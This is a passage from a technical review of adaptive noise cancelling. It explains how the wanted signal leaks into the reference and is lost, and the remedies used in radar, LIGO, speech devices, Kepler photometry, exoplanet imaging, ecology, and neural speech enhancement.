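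*Training and signal cancellation in adaptive radar* lists two usual remedies: protecting a wider range of directions around the expected one, or adjusting the steering vector. Both 1996 papers instead favour a method based on the main patterns in the covariance, which they found more robust than sample matrix inversion when the target was in the training data. Cheng and colleagues similarly turned down only the few strongest patterns in PAPER's data. This approach depends on the interference being much stronger than the wanted signal, because a strong enough target would also be among the main patterns.

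## How leakage is detected and prevented

A canceller's output power can't reveal leakage, because it falls whether the filter removes noise or speech. Measuring the inputs as well isn't enough, since a canceller with leakage and one without can have the same averages.

In the earlier example, the speech has a power of 10, the noise has a power of 1 and half the speech's amplitude leaks into the reference. The primary input then has a power of 11, the reference has a power of 3.5, and their correlation is 6. A second cockpit with no leakage can produce the same three values. Its pilot speaks faintly, with a power of 0.71, while the noise has a power of 3.5 in the reference and reaches the pilot's microphone at 1.71 times its amplitude in the reference. LMS therefore settles at a weight of 1.71 in both cockpits and leaves an output power of 0.71, but the output is mostly inverted noise in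 the first cockpit and the pilot's intact voice in the second.

Engineers therefore need information from elsewhere. They can test the system with a known signal, or build in knowledge of the wanted signal, such as its direction or timing.

### Testing with a known signal

An injection test can reveal leakage only if the test signal enters where the real one does. If an engineer adds a recorded voice to the primary input by computer, no copy reaches the reference. The test can then show losses from fast adaptation or too little data, but it will show no leakage, however badly the microphones are placed. Playing the voice through a loudspeaker at the pilot's position sends it to both microphones along the real paths. The engineer should also try several loudness levels, because the loss depends on the level. The calculation should count the whole output, including the cross term that PAPER-64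 omits.

*Regression of Suspension Violin Modes in KAGRA O3GK Data with Kalman Filters* (2025) describes a test of a filter that removes the ringing of the fibres holding the mirrors in KAGRA, a gravitational-wave detector in Japan. The researchers added a simulated signal, about 200 seconds long, from two merging neutron stars to the data before filtering, to check whether it survived. This tests the filter, but it can't show whether another sensor would respond to a real gravitational wave.

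### Safe and unsafe channels at LIGO

The LIGO detectors in the United States use physical injections to answer that question. Each detector is L-shaped, with arms 4 km long, and a passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms very slightly. The main output, the strain channel, records this change. More than 200,000 auxiliary channels record the state of the equipment and its surroundings.

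Researchers use auxiliary channels in two ways. They subtract noise that they can predict from an auxiliary channel, which is ordinary noise cancelling. According to *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Observing Runs* (2021), subtracting noise from the jitter of the laser beam increased the range of the detector at Hanford, Washington, by an average of 20% in the second run. They also use the channels as vetoes, which means they may reject an apparent gravitational wave as noise if an auxiliary channel shows a disturbance at the same moment. But if the channel responds to gravitational waves, the veto will reject real ones, so LIGO calls such a channel unsafe.

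Nobody can trace every connection between so many channels, so the researchers imitate a gravitational wave and check which channels respond. They push on a mirror with an auxiliary laser, which changes the length of an arm much as a wave would. In *A Coincidence Null-Test for Poisson-Distributed Events*, Essick, Mo and Katsavounidis (2020) analysed 84 such short bursts at the detector in Livingston, Louisiana, covering 28 combinations of frequency and strength, each repeated three times.

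Auxiliary channels have disturbances of their own, some of which will coincide with a burst by chance. If a channel has λ disturbances per second, the probability that one falls within τ seconds of a given moment, before or after, is

p = 1 − exp(−2λτ)

If a channel has one disturbance every ten seconds, the probability that one falls within 0.05 seconds of a given burst is about 1%. Among 5,500 such channels, about 55 would appear to respond to a single burst by chance. The probability that a channel would match all three repeats that closely is one in a million. Essick and colleagues found that at least three repeats were needed to separate safe from unsafe channels cleanly.

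The LIGO team's analysis identified 69 unsafe channels at Livingston, several of them previously unsuspected. The team also excluded 64 channels that measured similar things and 45 that had been on earlier lists.

*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) reported an earlier test that used three sets of 12 loud injections at both detectors and found responses only in obviously related channels. The third-run tests found responses in less obvious ones, including a group of alignment channels that the researchers had thought were far enough from the strain measurement to be safe. The researchers also suspect that some magnetometers respond to strong waves. A strong wave would make the control system push harder to hold the mirrors still, and a nearby magnetometer would record the magnetic field from the electronics that do the pushing. Even the loudest test signals may be too weak to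 reveal this effect. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Observing Runs* argues that the effect shouldn't matter for vetoes, because nobody expects a real wave that loud.

The test can't assess the channels that record the injection itself, since they respond every time. Real gravitational waves avoid this problem, but Essick and colleagues tried the test with one from 2017 and found it too weak to use alone. Catching all the known unsafe channels would have required wrongly flagging about 25 others.

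Connections can also change when engineers replace equipment. In *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts*, Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues (2026) report routine injections during the second part of the fourth run, from April 2024 to January 2025. They tested about 5,000 channels and saw no significant change in which were safe.

A channel that is safe for vetoes may still be slightly unsafe for subtraction. A veto responds only to disturbances that stand out, but a canceller uses the reference all the time, so a leak too faint to notice in any one burst can still remove a small part of the wave. LIGO can test for this more directly with simulated signals. *Monitoring of Continuous-Wave Hardware Injections in LIGO Interferometers* (Baxi, Leviton and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team moved the mirrors continuously throughout the fourth run to simulate steady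 waves from 18 neutron stars, at frequencies from 12 to 2,991 Hz. Six were strong enough to detect in a day's data, and the rest needed longer.

If data cleaning removed part of a real wave, these simulated waves should also come out too weak or with the wrong timing. Baxi and colleagues report that the monitoring helped validate the cleaning methods. The simulated waves are also in the public data, and *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (2026) recommends them as an end-to-end check on noise subtraction. But each one covers only a very narrow frequency band, so the check provides little information about the frequencies in between.

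### Removing the signal from the reference

The most direct way to prevent leakage is to remove the desired signal from the reference before the filter uses it. The Westerbork radio telescope did this by subtracting the signals of neighbouring dishes. In a room, the voice reaches each microphone with different echoes, so the engineer has to model that difference before subtracting.

Let P be the voice's path to the second microphone relative to the first, and P̂ the engineer's estimate of it. The new reference is x − P̂d, and the speech left in it is (P − P̂)s. In the example with a leak of one half, P is 0.5. A perfect estimate gives a new reference of 0.5n, which contains no speech, and a weight of 2 recovers the voice exactly. If the estimate is 10% too low, at 0.45, the new reference is 0.05s + 0.55n. By the reciprocal formula, the output's signal-to-noise ratio is then about 12, which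 is far better than the 0.4 after ordinary cancelling but only slightly better than the 10 in the untouched recording.

*Spatial Source Subtraction Based on Incomplete Measurements of Relative Transfer Function* (Koldovský, Málek and Gannot, 2014) explains why the path is hard to estimate. Describing a room's echoes can take thousands of numbers, and these change when the person moves. The calculation is easy if the person speaks for a while without noise, but people use noise cancellers in noisy places, where noise-free speech may not be available.

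One method relies on the noise being steadier than speech. At each frequency, the engineer measures the power at the first microphone and its correlation with the second, over many short stretches of sound. As the voice gets louder and softer, the two measurements rise and fall together along a straight line. The slope of the line is the path P, and steady noise changes only its intercept. The method becomes inaccurate if the noise also varies, as a second voice would.

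Koldovský and colleagues propose keeping the estimate only at frequencies where the speech is much stronger than the noise. They fill in the other frequencies by finding a set of echoes that fits the part they kept and has few large values. In tests on real recordings, this improved most of the standard estimates they started from.

### Adapting on one set of signals and listening to another

Fast adaptation causes losses even when the reference is clean. Adapting only during pauses in speech, as Harrison did, avoids them. Kenneth Duvall found a way to do something similar for antennas while the signal is present.

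His arrangement has two beamformers. The first receives only the differences between neighbouring antennas' signals, which contain the jammer but not the wanted signal, and adapts to reject the jammer. The second receives the antennas' full signals and produces the output. It uses weights copied from the first and doesn't adapt by itself.

It isn't obvious that weights learned from differences will work on the original signals. They do because the antennas are evenly spaced, so a jammer reaches each one with the same extra shift in timing. If q stands for that shift, the jammer at successive antennas is

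J, Jq, Jq², Jq³, …

and the differences between neighbours are

J(q − 1), Jq(q − 1), Jq²(q − 1), …

The second list is the first multiplied by q − 1, so weights that make one list add up to zero do the same for the other. The argument applies to each jammer separately, so it also holds when several are present.

Widrow and colleagues tested Duvall's design with the same signal, jammer and adaptation speed that had left the Frost beamformer's distortion only 6 dB below the signal. With Duvall's design, the distortion was 110 dB below the signal, or a hundred-billionth of its power. Because the wanted signal doesn't affect the weights, even a jammer at exactly the same frequency can't make the beamformer cancel it.

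Real antennas would not reach 110 dB. If one were 1% more sensitive than its neighbour, subtracting their outputs would leave 1% of the signal's amplitude, only 40 dB below the original. Widrow and colleagues say they did not yet understand the effects of imperfect components.

Widrow and colleagues also proposed moving the whole antenna array from side to side, which they called spatial dither. If the array moves at right angles to the look direction, a distant signal from that direction arrives unchanged, while the jammer's timing shifts with every movement. This breaks up the steady relationship between jammer and signal, much as varying the delay does in a hearing aid. In a simulation, moving the array to a random position every 20 samples spread a pure-tone jammer over a wide band of frequencies. The wanted signal was still somewhat distorted, but far less than without the movement.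 They expected spatial dither to protect the signal less well than Duvall's design, but it has the advantage of also scrambling jammers designed to exploit the beamformer.

### Estimating the leak and subtracting it

When the direction or path isn't known in advance, a canceller can try to estimate the leak as it runs. The crosstalk-resistant canceller does this with a second adaptive filter, which estimates the speech in the reference from the canceller's output, since that output should be nearly pure speech. The cross-coupled canceller is an equivalent design.

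Let h be the path of the noise to the primary microphone and g the path of the speech to the reference microphone:

d = s + hn

x = n + gs

The second filter, v, produces a cleaned reference r, and the first filter, w, uses it to cancel the noise:

r = x − ve

e = d − wr

If w = h and v = g, these equations give r = n and e = s (unless hg is exactly 1), so noise and speech are completely separated without distortion. In the running example, where h is 1 and g is 0.5, a weight of 1 now removes all the noise without halving the speech, because the second filter takes the speech out of the reference.

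The difficulty is getting the filters to settle at those values. LMS adjusts w in proportion to e times r, and it adjusts v in proportion to r times e. With one weight each and no delays, both filters stop adjusting when e and r are uncorrelated, which is one condition for two unknowns. In the example, three of the many settings that meet it are:

| First filter, w | Second filter, v | Output |
|---|---|---|
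| 1 | 0.5 | The speech, undistorted |
| 1.71 | 0 | The same damaged speech as from an ordinary canceller |
| 0 | 0.55 | The primary input, unchanged |

The second filter in Sugiyama's version uses only past outputs, because the current output can't be computed until the reference has been cleaned. This suits a leak that arrives at least one sample late, as it usually does. The two filters then have to remove correlations at many different delays, which rules out many false solutions.

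Even then, speech in the output disturbs the first filter, and noise in the cleaned reference disturbs the second. An error in either filter makes the other's input less clean. Sugiyama concludes that the design does not solve the leakage problem unless something also controls how fast the filters adapt.

### Slowing down when the speaker talks

Sugiyama's paired filters provide that control. A subfilter adapts quickly all the time, and the power of its output divided by the power of its noise estimate gives a rough signal-to-noise ratio. As this ratio rises, the system reduces the step size of the main filter, which produces the sound the listener hears. In the test described below, the step size could fall from 0.4 to 1/64. The ratio lags by about 64 samples because it is averaged over 128, so the system delays the main filter's inputs by the same amount, 8 milliseconds. Without this delay,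 the main filter would still be adapting quickly at the start of each word.

Sugiyama tested the design on speech mixed with the noise of a diesel engine recorded in a tank. During speech, the distortion was up to 15 dB lower than with an earlier method of varying the step size. Distortion here means the power of everything in the output other than the true speech, so it includes leftover noise. Twenty listeners also rated the sound on a five-point scale:

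| Recording | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Clean speech | 4.81 |
| Paired filters | 3.79 |
| Plain canceller | 2.60 |
| No cancelling | 1.15 |

The reference contained no speech in this test, so the improvement came from better control of adaptation. To handle leakage, Sugiyama combined paired filters with the cross-coupled design, using one pair for the noise and another for the leaked speech. The filters that model the leak adapt faster when speech dominates the reference and more slowly when noise dominates.

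In a simulation with a leak of one quarter, the combined design reduced distortion by up to 15 dB compared with paired filters alone. Halfway through, the noise fell by 10 dB, which raised the signal-to-noise ratio to 16 dB in the primary input and −2 dB in the reference. By the reciprocal formula, an ordinary canceller would then lower the ratio from 16 dB at the primary input to 2 dB at the output. The combined design showed no increase in distortion after the change.

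A later version, for the robot shown at Aichi, had one microphone on the robot's forehead and another on its back. Thirty people gave it 150 spoken commands with a television playing. When a commercial played quietly from the side or behind, and the person speaking was half a metre away, the robot recognised commands as well as it did without noise. It did worse with a news programme, whose sound was more like the commands.

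All these designs estimate the speech level from the canceller's own output, so an error can grow. If the filter has wrongly removed some of the speech, the output looks like leftover noise, so the step size stays large and the filter may remove more speech. Sugiyama and Miyahara describe this kind of runaway error in *A Low Distortion Noise Canceller with a Novel Stepsize Control* and add several safeguards. One reduces the step size more sharply as the estimated speech level rises. Another subtracts the noise estimate only when doing so lowers the power, which stops a badly adjusted filter from adding noise but can't stop it from removing speech.

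They compared their canceller with five smartphones, using software that predicts listeners' ratings. In street noise, the canceller scored 3.01 and the phones scored between 2.39 and 2.67. Each score reflects a whole processing chain, which in their system includes a separate noise suppressor, so the step-size control may account for only part of the difference.

In *Robust Adaptive Noise Canceller Algorithm with SNR-Based Stepsize Control*, Sugiyama measures the noise level at each microphone during a short period before anyone speaks. This reduced the error in the filter's weights by up to 8 dB, but it won't work if someone is already talking when the device starts.

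### Putting a price on lost speech

Another approach is to change what the filter minimises. In the one-weight model, the output power is

E[e²] = S − 2awS + a²w²S + (1 − w)²N

The term −2awS rewards the filter for removing speech. The speech-distortion-weighted Wiener filter has an objective without that reward. It minimises the leftover noise plus a charge for any change to the speech:

cost = (1 − w)²N + λa²w²S

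Here a²w²S is the power of the speech that the filter subtracts, and λ is a trade-off parameter that sets how much this distortion counts compared with noise. (Engineers often write the parameter as 1/μ, but μ already stands for the step size here.) The best weight is

w = N / (N + λa²S)

The weight can no longer rise above 1, the value that cancels the noise. With λ = 1, the cost is the average squared difference between the output and the true speech, which is the error the engineer cares about. The table gives the results for the running example.

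| λ | Weight | Speech gain | Noise gain | Output signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | no noise left |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 11 |

Minimising the output power gave a ratio of 0.4. Every row here is better, and the choice between them depends on the use. A speech recogniser might need the voice unaltered, while a person listening over a radio might accept more distortion to get less noise.

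The filter needs a value for a²S, the power of the leaked speech, which it can't measure directly. A common method is to measure the reference power during speech and subtract the power measured during a pause. In the example, that gives 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, which is correct. But if the engine gets louder when the pilot starts talking, the method counts the extra noise as speech. The method also requires a reliable way to recognise pauses.

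A cruder method is to limit the size of the weights, which engineers call a norm constraint. One version adds a penalty δw² to the output power, and the best weight becomes

w = (aS + N) / (a²S + N + δ)

This has the same effect as adding unrelated noise of power δ to the reference. It is also the one-weight form of adding a constant to the diagonal, which reduced signal loss in the toy model of the PAPER data.

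A limit on the weight works well against small leaks. For a leak of a, removing the speech completely takes a weight of 1/a, which is 20 when the leak is 5%. If the engineer knows that the noise never needs a weight above 2, a limit of 2 lets the filter cancel all the noise while removing at most 10% of the speech's amplitude. With a leak of one half, a weight of 2 removes all the speech, so the same limit gives no protection. In the running example, a penalty of 2.5 would bring the weight down from 1.71 to the correct value of 1. But if the leak disappeared, the penalty would hold the weight at 0.29 and leave half the noise power.

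### Treating every input as a mixture

Blind source separation treats every sensor's signal as a different mixture of the same independent sources and estimates all of those sources. It does not designate one sensor as the primary and another as the reference.

Averages of products of two samples can't separate the sources on their own, as the two cockpits showed. A method that uses only those averages can make its outputs uncorrelated, but many other combinations of those outputs are also uncorrelated. The method in *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiogram Extraction* (Zarzoso and Nandi, 2001) chooses between them using averages of products of four samples, which depend on the shapes of the waveforms. A heartbeat is mostly flat with sharp spikes, and a mixture of two heartbeats is less so. The method fails if more than one source has the bell-shaped distribution of random noise, because mixtures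 of such sources have the same bell shape.

Zarzoso and Nandi compared the method with a canceller on recordings from a pregnant woman's skin. The wanted signal was the fetus's heartbeat, and the main noise was the mother's much stronger one. Five electrodes on the abdomen picked up both heartbeats. Three on the chest seemed to pick up only the mother's, so they served as references, as in Widrow's work on the same problem in the 1970s. The canceller had 50 weights for each reference. Zarzoso and Nandi calculated the Wiener solution directly to give the canceller the best possible conditions.

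The canceller recovered a fairly clear fetal heartbeat from four of the five abdominal electrodes. The fifth had a slow drift, probably from the mother's breathing, that the filter could not remove because it hardly appeared at the chest electrodes. Blind separation isolated the drift as a separate source and gave cleaner heartbeats at every electrode. It also worked with three abdominal electrodes and no chest electrodes, so it did not need a clean reference.

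The separated signals included a fetal heartbeat at the chest, where none was visible in the original recordings. The references may therefore have contained some leakage, but Zarzoso and Nandi thought the processing might have exaggerated its size. They had no separate recording of the fetal heart and judged the results by eye, so how accurately either method preserved the shape of the heartbeat cannot be determined from the comparison.

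Blind separation also returns its sources in no particular order, so the researchers here had to identify the fetal ones by eye. Versions that run continuously needed more data to settle than a canceller did. The body is a favourable case because electrical signals reach all the electrodes at almost the same time. In a room with echoes, the method would have to estimate thousands of parameters, and Koldovský and colleagues note that its accuracy falls as the number of parameters grows.

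### What each design needs to know

The choice between these designs depends largely on what the engineer knows about the wanted signal before switching the system on.

| Design | What the engineer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Subtracting neighbouring sensors, including Duvall's beamformer | The signal's direction, or its path from one sensor to the next, and how well the sensors match |
| Spatial dither | The signal's direction, and that its source is far away |
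| Crosstalk-resistant canceller | That the leak arrives late enough for the second filter to model it, and when to adapt each filter |
| Step-size control | Roughly how strong the signal is compared with the noise at each moment |
| Limit on the weights | The largest weights needed to cancel the noise |
| Distortion-weighted objective | The power of the leaked signal, and how much distortion is acceptable |
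| Blind source separation | That the sources are independent, have suitable waveforms and do not outnumber the sensors, and how to recognise the wanted one |

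## Learned models in place of the linear filter

A neural network could replace the canceller's weighted sum and imitate distortions that a linear filter can't. If the network is still trained to minimize the output's power, it has the same fault as the linear filter, and it can also remove some signals that a linear filter would keep.

Let g(x) be whatever the model computes from the reference. The output is then e = d − g(x), and the lowest average squared output comes from

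g(x) = E[d | x]

This is the conditional mean, the average of the primary input over all occasions when the reference was x. Since d = s + n, it equals E[s | x] + E[n | x]. The canceller therefore subtracts any speech that the model can predict from the reference, along with the noise.

Mishaly, Wolf and Nachmani (2025), in *Deep Active Speech Cancellation with Multi-Band Mamba Network*, built a system that cancels speech on purpose. They trained a network to drive a loudspeaker, as in noise-cancelling headphones, and minimise what a microphone near the listener still picks up. This objective does not distinguish a voice from an engine. In a simulated room, the system reduced engine noise by about 19 dB and babble, the sound of many people talking, by about 20 dB. It also cancelled individual voices, by up to 6.2 dB more than earlier methods.

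### Half-sibling regression

Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues (2015), in *Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes*, worked out when this kind of subtraction is safe for any regression model. They assume that a measurement Y is the sum of the quantity of interest, Q, and an error f(N), where N is a hidden source of noise and f is an unknown function. N also affects some other measurements, X. In a canceller, Y would be the primary input, Q the wanted signal, f(N) the noise and X the reference. Their estimate of Q is

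Q̂ = Y − E[Y | X]

They call the method half-sibling regression because X and Y are like children who share one parent, N. Y's other parent is Q.

If X is independent of Q, the method recovers Q up to a constant, its average, with a mean squared error of

E[(Q̂ − (Q − E[Q]))²] = E[Var(f(N) | X)]

The right side is the part of the noise that no model could predict from X. The proof is short. Substituting Q + f(N) for Y gives

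Q̂ = Q − E[Q | X] + f(N) − E[f(N) | X]

If X carries no information about Q, then E[Q | X] is the constant E[Q], and the only remaining error comes from the noise. Otherwise, the method also removes whatever part of Q is predictable from X, a risk that Schölkopf and colleagues warn about.

The error can be small if there are many references. Suppose the noise has a power of 1, and each reference sensor picks it up along with independent noise of power 0.25. If all these signals are Gaussian, one sensor leaves an error of 0.2. Ten sensors leave only 0.024, because their independent noises average out. But each extra reference adds weights, which increases the loss from overfitting when data are scarce.

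### Why zero correlation is no longer enough

A fixed linear filter cannot cancel any part of a signal that is uncorrelated with every reference sample. A flexible model can also use squares, products and other functions of those samples, so it can cancel part of the signal unless the signal is uncorrelated with every function the model can produce.

Suppose the reference carries z, a random number with a standard normal distribution, and the wanted signal is z² − 1. Their correlation is

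E[z(z² − 1)] = E[z³] − E[z] = 0

because positive and negative values of z cancel out. The best linear weight is therefore zero, and the signal keeps its full power of 2. A model that can square its input learns g(z) = z² − 1 and removes the signal entirely. The output power falls to zero, which is a perfect score by the measure it was trained on.

A voice with a pitch of 100 Hz also has a harmonic at 200 Hz. If only the 100 Hz component leaks into the reference, a fixed linear filter can't affect the harmonic. But squaring a 100 Hz tone produces a 200 Hz tone, so a network could rebuild the harmonic and subtract it, provided the timing between the two components stays steady.

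Independence protects the signal from every model, but the proof requires only that E[Q | X] be constant. For example, if the signal were z and the reference carried z², the two would be dependent, but any value of z² would be equally likely to come from a positive or a negative z. The best prediction of the signal would then be zero, so the model would remove none of it. Engineers can rarely count on such a symmetry, but they can sometimes argue for independence on physical grounds, as astronomers do for stars that are light years apart.

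### Starlight from the Kepler telescope

NASA's Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of about 150,000 stars for more than four years to detect the small dip when a planet passes in front of its star. A planet like Earth would dim a star like the Sun by less than one part in 10,000, for less than half a day, once a year. Telescope movements of about a hundredth of a pixel caused errors at least as large as the required accuracy. These errors affect many stars at once, so other stars can serve as references.

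The Causal Pixel Model of Schölkopf and colleagues predicts each pixel of a star from about 4,000 pixels belonging to about 150 other stars. They chose stars of similar brightness on the same camera chip, at least 20 pixels from the target star so that its stray light would not reach the pixels used for prediction. They also tried a nonlinear model, but it did no better than a linear one.

A month of data contains only about 1,300 measurements of each pixel, far fewer than the 4,000 weights, so an unrestrained fit could reproduce anything in the data, including the planet's signal. The model therefore penalises large weights. In *A Causal, Data-Driven Approach to Modeling the Kepler Data*, Wang, Hogg and colleagues (2015) also correct each measurement using weights fitted only to data taken more than nine hours before or after it. A planet that crosses its star in a few hours then can't influence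 the weights used to correct its own dip.

The model also uses the target star's own earlier and later brightness, so that it can remove the star's natural variations. Because these inputs contain the target's light, the nine-hour gap applies to them too. As in a hearing aid, only what the model can't predict from a delayed copy remains. This removes slow changes in the star but leaves a single short dip. Wang and colleagues warn that the model could also remove the dips of planets with short orbits, because those dips recur within the 30 days or so of data used for fitting.

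Schölkopf and colleagues compared the model with NASA's standard processing on 1,000 stars, half of them similar to the Sun. Their model left less noise overall, measured over 12 hours, which is roughly how long an Earth-like planet takes to cross its star. Lower noise is weak evidence by itself for any canceller, so Wang and colleagues rely instead on artificial dips that they injected into real pixel data. They report that these dips came through undistorted. The dips from known planets around three example stars also survived.

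Such injections don't test for leakage into the reference pixels. Wang and colleagues list electronic crosstalk between detectors as a possible fault in Kepler, and a gap of 20 pixels may not prevent it.

Schölkopf and colleagues found that the model removed some of the stars' real variation. Within a single month, one of the 150 reference stars may happen to brighten and fade at nearly the same rate as the target, and the regression then uses it to cancel the target's changes. They consider it extremely unlikely that the dip in brightness caused by a planet would be cancelled this way, because such dips are rare.

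### Planets beside their stars

A few planets are bright enough to photograph directly, but even a hot giant planet is typically 1,000 to 10,000 times fainter than its star. Starlight scattered by the atmosphere and the telescope forms speckles that look much like planets. Astronomers tell them apart by movement. As the Earth turns, a planet traces an arc around its star in the images, while the speckles stay still or move at random.

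The usual way to remove speckles is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the strongest patterns of variation in a series of images and subtracts them. *Use the 4S (Signal-Safe Speckle Subtraction)* (Bonse, Gebhard and colleagues, 2024) reports that this can remove more than 95% of a planet's light close to the star, because PCA with many patterns learns the shape that the telescope gives to any point of light, including a planet. In one test with two artificial planets, the outer one was clearest with about 300 patterns, but the inner one was no longer visible at that setting.

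Gebhard, Bonse and colleagues (2022), in *Half-sibling regression meets exoplanet imaging*, predicted each pixel's brightness over time from other pixels. These included pixels around the target pixel and a disc of pixels on the opposite side of the star, because speckles of starlight tend to be symmetrical about the star. They excluded everything within 9 pixels of the target, about twice the width of a planet's image. They divided the images into three sets and corrected each set with a model fitted to the other two.

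Even so, the basic method removed much of the light from bright planets. Every third image went into the same set, so a planet that took many images to cross a pixel appeared in all three sets. The reference pixels couldn't predict its arrival, but the model also fitted a constant, which rose by the planet's average brightness over the observation. If a planet spent a fifth of the observation in a pixel, the method would subtract about a fifth of its light. The planet also distorted the other weights. Kepler's nine-hour gap avoids this problem because it keeps a short dip out of the fit.

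Gebhard and colleagues solved the problem by guessing when a planet might cross each pixel. They either left the images from that time out of the fit, or gave the model the expected rise and fall in brightness as an extra input and didn't subtract the part that input explained. They tried 32 possible times for each pixel and kept a guess only if other pixels along the planet's arc were consistent with it.

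They tested this by adding 630 artificial planets, one at a time, to each of three real sets of images. For nearly all planets bright enough to detect, the measured brightness was close to the true value, whereas PCA generally made planets too faint. The new method's detection limits were as good as PCA's or better, and in the best cases it could detect planets more than 2.5 times fainter than PCA could. When a planet was too faint for the method to recognise, the correction reverted to the basic version and much of the planet's light was lost.

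Bonse and colleagues instead restricted the noise model's weights so that it was less able to learn the planet's shape. On 11 sets of archived images, their method could detect planets up to four times fainter than PCA could. It also revealed the planet AF Lep b in images taken in 2011, 11 years before its discovery. PCA does not show the planet in those images.

### When the signal and reference share a known cause

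Half-sibling regression removes real changes if the signal and reference vary together for a reason other than noise. In moth surveys, for example, researchers attract moths to a lit white surface and count each species, but fewer moths come when the moon is bright. Moonlight affects the counts of many species at once, so the counts of other species could serve as references. But many species also become more or less common with the seasons, and a correction based on other species would remove part of that real change.

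Shankar, Sheldon and colleagues (2021), in *Three-quarter Sibling Regression for Denoising Observational Data*, developed a method for cases where the common cause is known. If T is the day of the year, Y the count of one species and X the counts of the others, their estimate is

Q̂ = Y − E[Y − E[Y | T] | T, X]

The method first predicts each species' count from the day of the year and calculates how far the actual count differs from that prediction. To correct one species' count, it predicts that species' difference from the other species' differences, then subtracts only this predicted difference from the original count. The seasonal pattern never enters the correction, so it stays in the data.

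The method requires that, for any day of the year, the species' true numbers are independent of the other species' counts. If the counting errors also average to zero for each day of the year, the corrected counts are on average at least as accurate as the raw ones. If the errors are additive and independent of the date, the error that remains after correction is the part that no model could predict from the date and the other species' counts.

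Shankar and colleagues tried both methods on several years of counts from one site. The table gives averages for the eight species they list.

| | Raw counts | Half-sibling | Three-quarter sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the moon's brightness | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Variation kept (standard deviation) | 100% | 85% | 94% |

Half-sibling regression was slightly better at removing the moon's influence, but it also removed more of the variation in the counts. To find out whether that variation was real, Shankar and colleagues used each year's corrected counts to predict other years' counts on moonless nights. Three-quarter sibling regression gave the best predictions of any method trained on a single year, and even beat a model given the moon's brightness. Half-sibling regression gave worse predictions than the raw counts did.

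The method can't distinguish an unmeasured common cause from a counting error. If an unmeasured cold spell reduced several species at once, the method would treat part of the decline as a counting error. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured causes may explain some of the correlation between species in their data.

### Networks trained against clean speech

Most neural networks for cleaning up speech receive one noisy recording and no separate noise reference. Researchers usually train them on clean speech mixed with noise, so they know the correct output. *Generalizability of Predictive and Generative Speech Enhancement Models to Pathological Speakers* (2025) describes two common designs. One estimates how much to turn down each small patch of time and frequency. The other computes the cleaned sound directly and is trained to minimise the average squared difference between that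 sound and the clean speech.

With this kind of training, a network no longer improves its score by removing speech it could have kept. This would prevent the damage from leakage even with two microphones. In the earlier example with a leak of one half, d = s + n and x = 0.5s + n. A model trained against s, and free to weight both inputs, would learn 2d − 2x, which is exactly s. The leak in use would still have to match the leak in the training data.

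Networks trained against clean speech still lose some of it, for a different reason. Suppose the network can only multiply the recording by a gain g. With speech power S and noise power N, the average squared error is

(1 − g)²S + g²N

which is lowest at g = S / (S + N). If speech and noise are equally strong, the best gain is 0.5. This halves the speech's amplitude, but it also halves the noise's, and the squared error is half what it would be if the network left the recording alone.

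| Signal-to-noise ratio | Best gain |
|---|---|
| −10 dB | 0.09 |
| 0 dB | 0.50 |
| 10 dB | 0.91 |
| 20 dB | 0.99 |

This effect is called shrinkage. Applying the same gain everywhere would only make the recording quieter, but a network applies a different gain at each moment and frequency, so it can keep a loud vowel almost intact and nearly delete a faint consonant.

The output of a more capable network approaches the average of all the clean recordings that could have produced the noisy one. If a consonant is equally likely to have been present or absent, the network produces it at half strength, and if two opposite waveforms are equally likely, it produces silence. In *DeepFilterGAN*, Serbest, Stojkovic and colleagues (2025) blame this averaging for such networks' tendency to remove speech, and show an example in which one deleted part of the speech.

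Shrinkage removes a smaller fraction of the speech as the speech gets louder, because the network's estimate becomes more certain, whereas leakage removes a larger fraction. Shrinkage also lowers the squared difference between the output and the true speech, while the speech that the canceller loses to leakage raises it.

### Denoising and word recognition

Several recent studies tested whether denoising makes words easier to recognise. The denoisers worked without a separate noise reference, so leakage can't explain the words they lost.

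De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people and several automatic speech recognisers to transcribe 30 recordings of speech in moderate noise, with signal-to-noise ratios between −2.5 and 10 dB. The recordings were either untreated or processed by one of five neural networks. The table shows the percentage of words correct for two of the networks, along with a software prediction of speech quality on a five-point scale.

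| Recording | Listeners | Whisper Large v3 Turbo | wav2vec2 | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1 | 98.1 | 96.1 | 4.59 |
| Noisy | 85.6 | 94.1 | 70.2 | 1.91 |
| Network trained on squared error | 81.2 | 91.4 | 81.1 | 2.80 |
| Diffusion model | 69.0 | 77.9 | 68.5 | 3.46 |

All five networks made the speech harder to transcribe, both for people and for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which was trained on a large and varied set of recordings that included noisy ones. The network trained on squared error did help wav2vec2, a simpler recogniser that is less robust to noise.

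Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. A diffusion model should be less prone to it, because it generates one plausible version of the clean speech instead of an average. Yet of the five, the diffusion model lost the most words and had the highest predicted quality. It can produce a clear sound that the speaker never made. De Oliveira and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such artefacts harm speech recognition more than leftover noise does, and that mixing some of the original recording back in can help.

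Serbest and colleagues tried to restore lost speech by adding a generative network after an ordinary one. In their example, it recovered part of the deleted speech, but only when it also received the original noisy recording. Across the whole test, an automatic recogniser correctly recognised 79.5% of words in the noisy recordings, 75.5% after the first network and 75.1% after both, but predicted sound quality rose from 1.88 to 2.66 to 3.12. *A Composite Predictive-Generative Approach to Monaural Universal Speech Enhancement* (2025) proposes blending the outputs of the two kinds of network, because the ordinary kind tends to remove too much speech and the generative kind may add false sounds in very noisy conditions.

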